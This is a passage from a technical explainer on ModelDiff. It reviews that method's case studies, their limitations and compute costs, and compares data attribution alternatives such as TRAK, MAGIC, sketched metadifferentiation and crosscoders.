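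For five of the six features, it was between 0.977 and 0.999. For human faces it was 0.740, still far above the near-zero value expected for two unrelated directions with 4,795 weights each. The new directions also picked out images with the same features as before.

ModelDiff can therefore find differences on images where the two algorithms usually give the same answer. The very high similarities on Living17 and CIFAR-10 are weaker evidence than they look, because the filter probably removed few images. Two models can disagree only if at least one is wrong, so, judging by the average accuracies, the filter could have removed at most about 29% of the test images for Living17 and 17% for CIFAR-10. On Waterbirds it could have removed up to 47%, which made the test harder, and both Waterbirds directions changed more than the other four.

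### Selection, accuracy and artificial edits

The case studies don't show whether someone using ModelDiff on a new problem should expect useful results from most components or only a few. The appendix shows the subpopulations for the first four or five components in each analysis, but Shah and colleagues tested only some of these components: the second and fifth on Living17, the first and second on CIFAR-10, and the third in each direction on Waterbirds. They don't explain why they chose these or report how many of the others suggested no clear feature.

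The selection is also one-sided. All four features from Living17 and CIFAR-10 matter more to the models trained with augmentation or low noise. ModelDiff produces candidate directions for the models trained without augmentation or with high noise too, but the studies name no feature that matters more to those models.

The two algorithms' average accuracies also differ by 7.3, 25.5 and 3.8 percentage points in the three studies. A more accurate model might simply have learned more of the useful cues, including spider webs. This could explain some of the six results, but not all of them, because the less accurate models responded more strongly to the yellow square and to both CIFAR-10 patches. Comparing algorithms of equal accuracy would be a better way to test this explanation.

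The edits are artificial. A photograph of a bear with a translucent web across it looks unlike anything in Living17, and models may react to it in ways that have little to do with real webs. The effect grows with opacity, but that doesn't remove this doubt, because a more opaque overlay also looks less natural.

Control edits would help show which features the models respond to. If a plain grid at the same opacity also raised confidence in "spider", the models would be responding to thin crossing lines in general. A red or blue square could show whether the Waterbirds models respond to yellow or to any bright patch. The published case studies do not report such controls.

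More realistic test images would be another improvement. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2024) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce images that optimise an objective calculated from a classifier, partly to uncover differences between classifiers. A similar generator could place a web behind a spider or a person behind a bird, so that the test images look more like the models' training photographs.

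## What does ModelDiff cost, and what are the alternatives?

Most of ModelDiff's compute goes to training the models that the datamodels are estimated from. Shah and colleagues trained 120,000 models per algorithm for Living17 and 50,000 per algorithm for each of Waterbirds and CIFAR-10. Each study compared two algorithms, so they trained 440,000 models in total. They sped up training with half-precision arithmetic and a data-loading library that let each GPU train three to four times as many models a day.

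*TRAK*, a later paper by Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), puts the time to train 5,000 small networks on CIFAR-10 at 2,500 minutes on one A100 GPU, or half a minute each. At that rate, training the 100,000 models in ModelDiff's CIFAR-10 case study would take one GPU about 35 days. Training 30,000 models on the full ImageNet dataset would take 525,000 minutes, or about a year.

### Training fewer models

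Shah and colleagues used Waterbirds to test whether fewer models would be enough. They estimated datamodels from 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 models and compared them with datamodels estimated from 50,000. With 5,000 models, the average cosine similarity to the 50,000-model datamodels was above 0.9. The top ten principal components of the 5,000-model and 50,000-model datamodels also explained similar amounts of variance in the datamodels from every sample size. They conclude that ModelDiff would find similar subpopulations with a tenth of the models.

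The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it compares whole datamodels rather than subpopulations or residuals, which are more sensitive to noise.

Waterbirds is also a favourable case for training fewer models, because it has only 4,795 training images. 50,000 models is about ten per image, and 5,000 is still about one per image. The CIFAR-10 study started with only one model per training image and the Living17 study with 1.4, so a tenfold cut there would leave far fewer models than weights to estimate. The penalty on the weights makes it possible to estimate them even then, but the Waterbirds result does not show how well this would work.

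### How TRAK avoids most of the retraining

The November 2022 ModelDiff preprint estimates every datamodel by retraining. Shah and colleagues noted that any way of estimating datamodels with less compute would also reduce the compute ModelDiff needs, because the later steps use only the datamodels' weights. TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel), which appeared in 2023, estimates similar scores from a few trained models.

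Logistic regression is a simple classifier based on a weighted sum of its inputs. A formula from 1981 estimates how the classifier's output would change if one training example were missing. TRAK approximates a neural network by a logistic regression so that it can use this formula. TRAK has five steps.

1. Treat the network's output as a linear function of its parameters, close to their final values. The output is $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. This turns the network into a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients. A gradient lists how much the output would change with each parameter.
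2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix. This shortens it from millions of entries to a few thousand, while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients.
3. Apply a simplified version of the formula. The score of training example $i$ for test example $x$ is

$$\tau(x)_i = \phi(x)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i),$$

where $\phi(x)$ and $\phi_i$ are the shortened gradients of the two examples, $\Phi$ is the table of shortened gradients for the whole training set, and $p_i$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class of example $i$. The last factor reduces the scores of training examples that the network already classifies confidently.

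4. Repeat this for several networks, each trained on a different random part of the training set, and average the results. (TRAK averages the $1-p_i$ factors separately from the rest of the formula, then multiplies the two averages.)
5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, and set those that would cross zero to zero. This removes small scores, much as the penalty does in a datamodel.

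### How accurate TRAK is

Park and colleagues judge attribution methods by the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS). They draw 100 random halves of the training set, train five networks on each half, and average the five outputs for a given test example. They then predict each average by adding up the method's scores for the training examples in that half. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over 2,000 test examples. A score of 1 means the method ranks the halves perfectly, and a score near 0 means its ranking is no better than chance.

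| Training data | Method | Models trained | GPU minutes | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRAK | 20 | 20 | 0.271 |
| CIFAR-10 | Datamodels | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | TRAK | 10 | 640 | 0.416 |
| QNLI | Datamodels | 20,000 | 176,000 | 0.344 |
| ImageNet | TRAK | 100 | 2,920 | 0.188 |
| ImageNet | Datamodels | 30,000 | 525,000 | 0.145 |

In these comparisons, TRAK scored higher than datamodels with less than a hundredth of the GPU time. Park and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 and QNLI, TRAK can match datamodels while running 100 to 1,000 times faster. Datamodels can still score higher than TRAK with enough trained models.

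All these scores are far below the 0.99 correlation that Ilyas and colleagues reported for datamodels. They calculated that correlation by pooling many test images and averaging 100 networks per subset. The LDS compares subsets separately for each test example and averages only five networks, so random variation between runs lowers it more.

### Using TRAK in ModelDiff

Park and colleagues repeated the Living17 case study with TRAK scores instead of datamodels. They used 100 models, compared with the 120,000 per algorithm that Shah and colleagues used, and report that total computation fell by a factor of 100. They also report finding similar features, and show that the method again picked out spiders on webs.

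This is encouraging, but it covers only one of the three case studies, and the researchers already knew what to look for. Spider webs also had one of the larger effects in the original experiments. Human faces would be a harder test because they changed the models' confidence by at most 4 percentage points.

TRAK scores correlate only weakly with datamodel weights. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues compared the two on the training examples with non-zero datamodel weights and found an average rank correlation of 0.26 with 100 models and 0.19 with 20. Errors in the datamodels account for some of the disagreement, but with TRAK scores ModelDiff would be subtracting one set of rough estimates from another, which would probably make the residuals noisier.

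Some of these errors may not average out across test examples. If a linear approximation is more accurate for one algorithm's networks than for the other's, that gap could look like a difference in how the algorithms use their training data. Testing an edit on the trained models would help catch this mistake.

TRAK is also less general than ModelDiff. It needs the gradients of the model's output, so it can't be used on decision trees or random forests.

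### More accurate attribution

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids TRAK's linear approximation of the network. It gives each training example a weight in the training loss and works backwards through every step of training to calculate exactly how a small change in that weight would affect the final output. It then predicts the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up their individual effects.

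MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 with a random 1% of CIFAR-10 removed, while earlier methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

These scores cannot be compared with those in the table above. MAGIC predicts the behaviour of one particular model, with the initial weights and the order of the data fixed, so there is no random variation between runs. Removing 1% of the data is also a much smaller change than removing half. Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC's predictions become less accurate as more data is removed, because the effects of the examples no longer simply add up.

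MAGIC takes little compute for one test example but a lot for a whole test set, because each example takes three to five times as much compute as training a model. Covering the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would take as much compute as 30,000 to 50,000 training runs per algorithm, which would save little compared with the 50,000 models that Shah and colleagues trained. MAGIC would also describe only one model, so comparing model classes would require repeating the calculation for several random seeds and averaging the results.

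The method also requires *smooth* training, in which a small change to the weight of an example has a predictable effect. Many standard training recipes are not smooth, so Ilyas and Engstrom modify them or start from a partly trained model. This could be a problem for ModelDiff, because modifying the recipes might remove the difference between them that someone wants to study.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for large test sets. One backward pass through training can measure the influence of every training example on a weighted combination of test outputs, instead of on a single output. The method measures influence on a limited number of these combinations and uses the results to estimate the scores for each test example. Each backward pass also needs a forward pass to work out how the result relates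 to the individual test examples.

They offer two ways of choosing the combinations. MAGE is designed to reproduce the full table of scores as closely as possible, so test examples with large scores count for more. SPELL weights every test example equally and is designed to achieve a high LDS. The following results are for SPELL with 500 test examples and 1% of the training data removed.

| Backward passes | LDS, CIFAR-10 | LDS, TinyStories (short stories) |
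|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (full MAGIC calculation) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

A fifth of the passes therefore gives about half of the full score. SPELL looks like the better match for ModelDiff, which also scales every test example's scores to the same length. But with few passes, SPELL keeps mainly the patterns that many test examples share, and could lose a feature that matters to only a few. If it kept different patterns for the two algorithms, it could also create residuals unrelated to the algorithms.

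### Differences that an average hides

Datamodels and TRAK estimate how training examples affect a model's average output over many runs. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point out that a training example can change the spread of outcomes while hardly changing the average. In a small regression problem, removing the example with the largest effect on the whole distribution of predictions moved the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. A different example had the largest effect on the average.

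They found similar examples in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their method identified training images whose removal would reduce the variation between runs with little effect on the average, and retraining confirmed the prediction. The LDS measures only how well a method predicts average outputs, so it does not test predictions about variation.

ModelDiff can also miss differences in how individual models behave, because datamodels describe the average over many models. Suppose every model trained with one algorithm relies slightly on spider webs, while a few models trained with another rely on them heavily and the rest not at all. The average reliance could be the same for both algorithms, and so could the datamodels. ModelDiff would then find no difference, even though the difference matters to someone about to train and deploy a single model.

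### Does model size change how models use data?

Model size is part of the learning algorithm, so ModelDiff could in principle compare a small network with a large one. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) examines the related question of whether a change in the training data affects small and large models alike. If it does, researchers can study the data with small models, which take less compute to train.

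Khaddaj and colleagues trained language models of different sizes on ten selections of text and measured their losses on six test sets. The selections generally ranked in much the same order for models with 57 million parameters as for models with 760 million, although the smaller models used 175 times less computing power. On some tasks this was true even when the small models answered no better than chance. The losses of the smallest models, with 40 million parameters, still tracked those of the large models on four test sets, but less closely on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering.

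They also calculated TRAK scores from small image classifiers and used the scores to predict the outputs of much larger classifiers. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even with classifiers 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply only when the classifiers were more than 1,000 times smaller.

Small models could therefore reduce the compute ModelDiff needs when the comparison isn't about model size. But these results don't show that small and large models use the same features. The language experiment compares whole selections of text rather than individual examples, and an LDS of 0.21 leaves most of the variation in the large classifiers' outputs unexplained. Two algorithms might also differ at one size and not at another, so any features found with small models are worth testing on the large ones.

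### Other ways to compare models

Datamodels can also give a single similarity score for two algorithms. Shah and colleagues take the cosine similarity between the two algorithms' datamodels for each test example and average it over the test set. In two comparisons, the training method affected this score more than the size of the network did. On Waterbirds, pre-trained ResNet-50s were more similar to pre-trained ResNet-18s than to ResNet-50s trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with high SGD noise were more similar to narrower networks trained the same way than to networks of the same width trained with low noise.

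Unlike CKA, which compares two individual networks, this score compares model classes. Neither method shows which features differ. Computing the score requires the same retraining as ModelDiff. Estimation noise also lowers the score, so even two sets of datamodels for the same algorithm would score below 1.

Other recent methods compare two fixed models through their activations, which requires access to the models' internals but no retraining. For vision models, Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts (RSVC) extracts visual concepts from one model's activations and tests how well the other model's activations can predict them. Poorly predicted concepts are candidate differences. Representational Difference Explanations (RDX) looks for groups of images that one model represents as similar and the other does not. Both methods produce sets of images for a person to interpret,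 much like ModelDiff's subpopulations.

For language models, researchers use *crosscoders*, which learn a shared list of features from two models' activations on the same text. Each feature has one set of weights for reconstructing the first model's activations and another for the second's. If one set is close to zero, the feature may be specific to the other model. A person or another language model then reads the passages that activate the feature most strongly and suggests what it represents.

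These methods suit someone who has two finished models and wants to know how they differ. They can't separate the effect of the training recipe from that of the random seed unless they are repeated on many pairs of models. A feature in the activations may have little effect on the output, so it needs a further test, as ModelDiff's subpopulations do.

A common comparison of this kind is between a base language model and its fine-tuned version. ModelDiff, as defined, does not apply here because the two models have different training sets. If the fine-tuning data served as the common training set, the base model's datamodel weights would all be zero, because the base model does not depend on that data, and ModelDiff could not scale them to length 1. The Waterbirds study avoids this problem because both algorithms train on the Waterbirds images.

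One could instead combine the pre-training and fine-tuning data into one training set and define the base model's algorithm as one that ignores the fine-tuning data. This would satisfy the definition, but estimating datamodels would mean repeating pre-training thousands of times. Many of the differences would also be uninformative, since only the fine-tuned model can depend on the fine-tuning examples.
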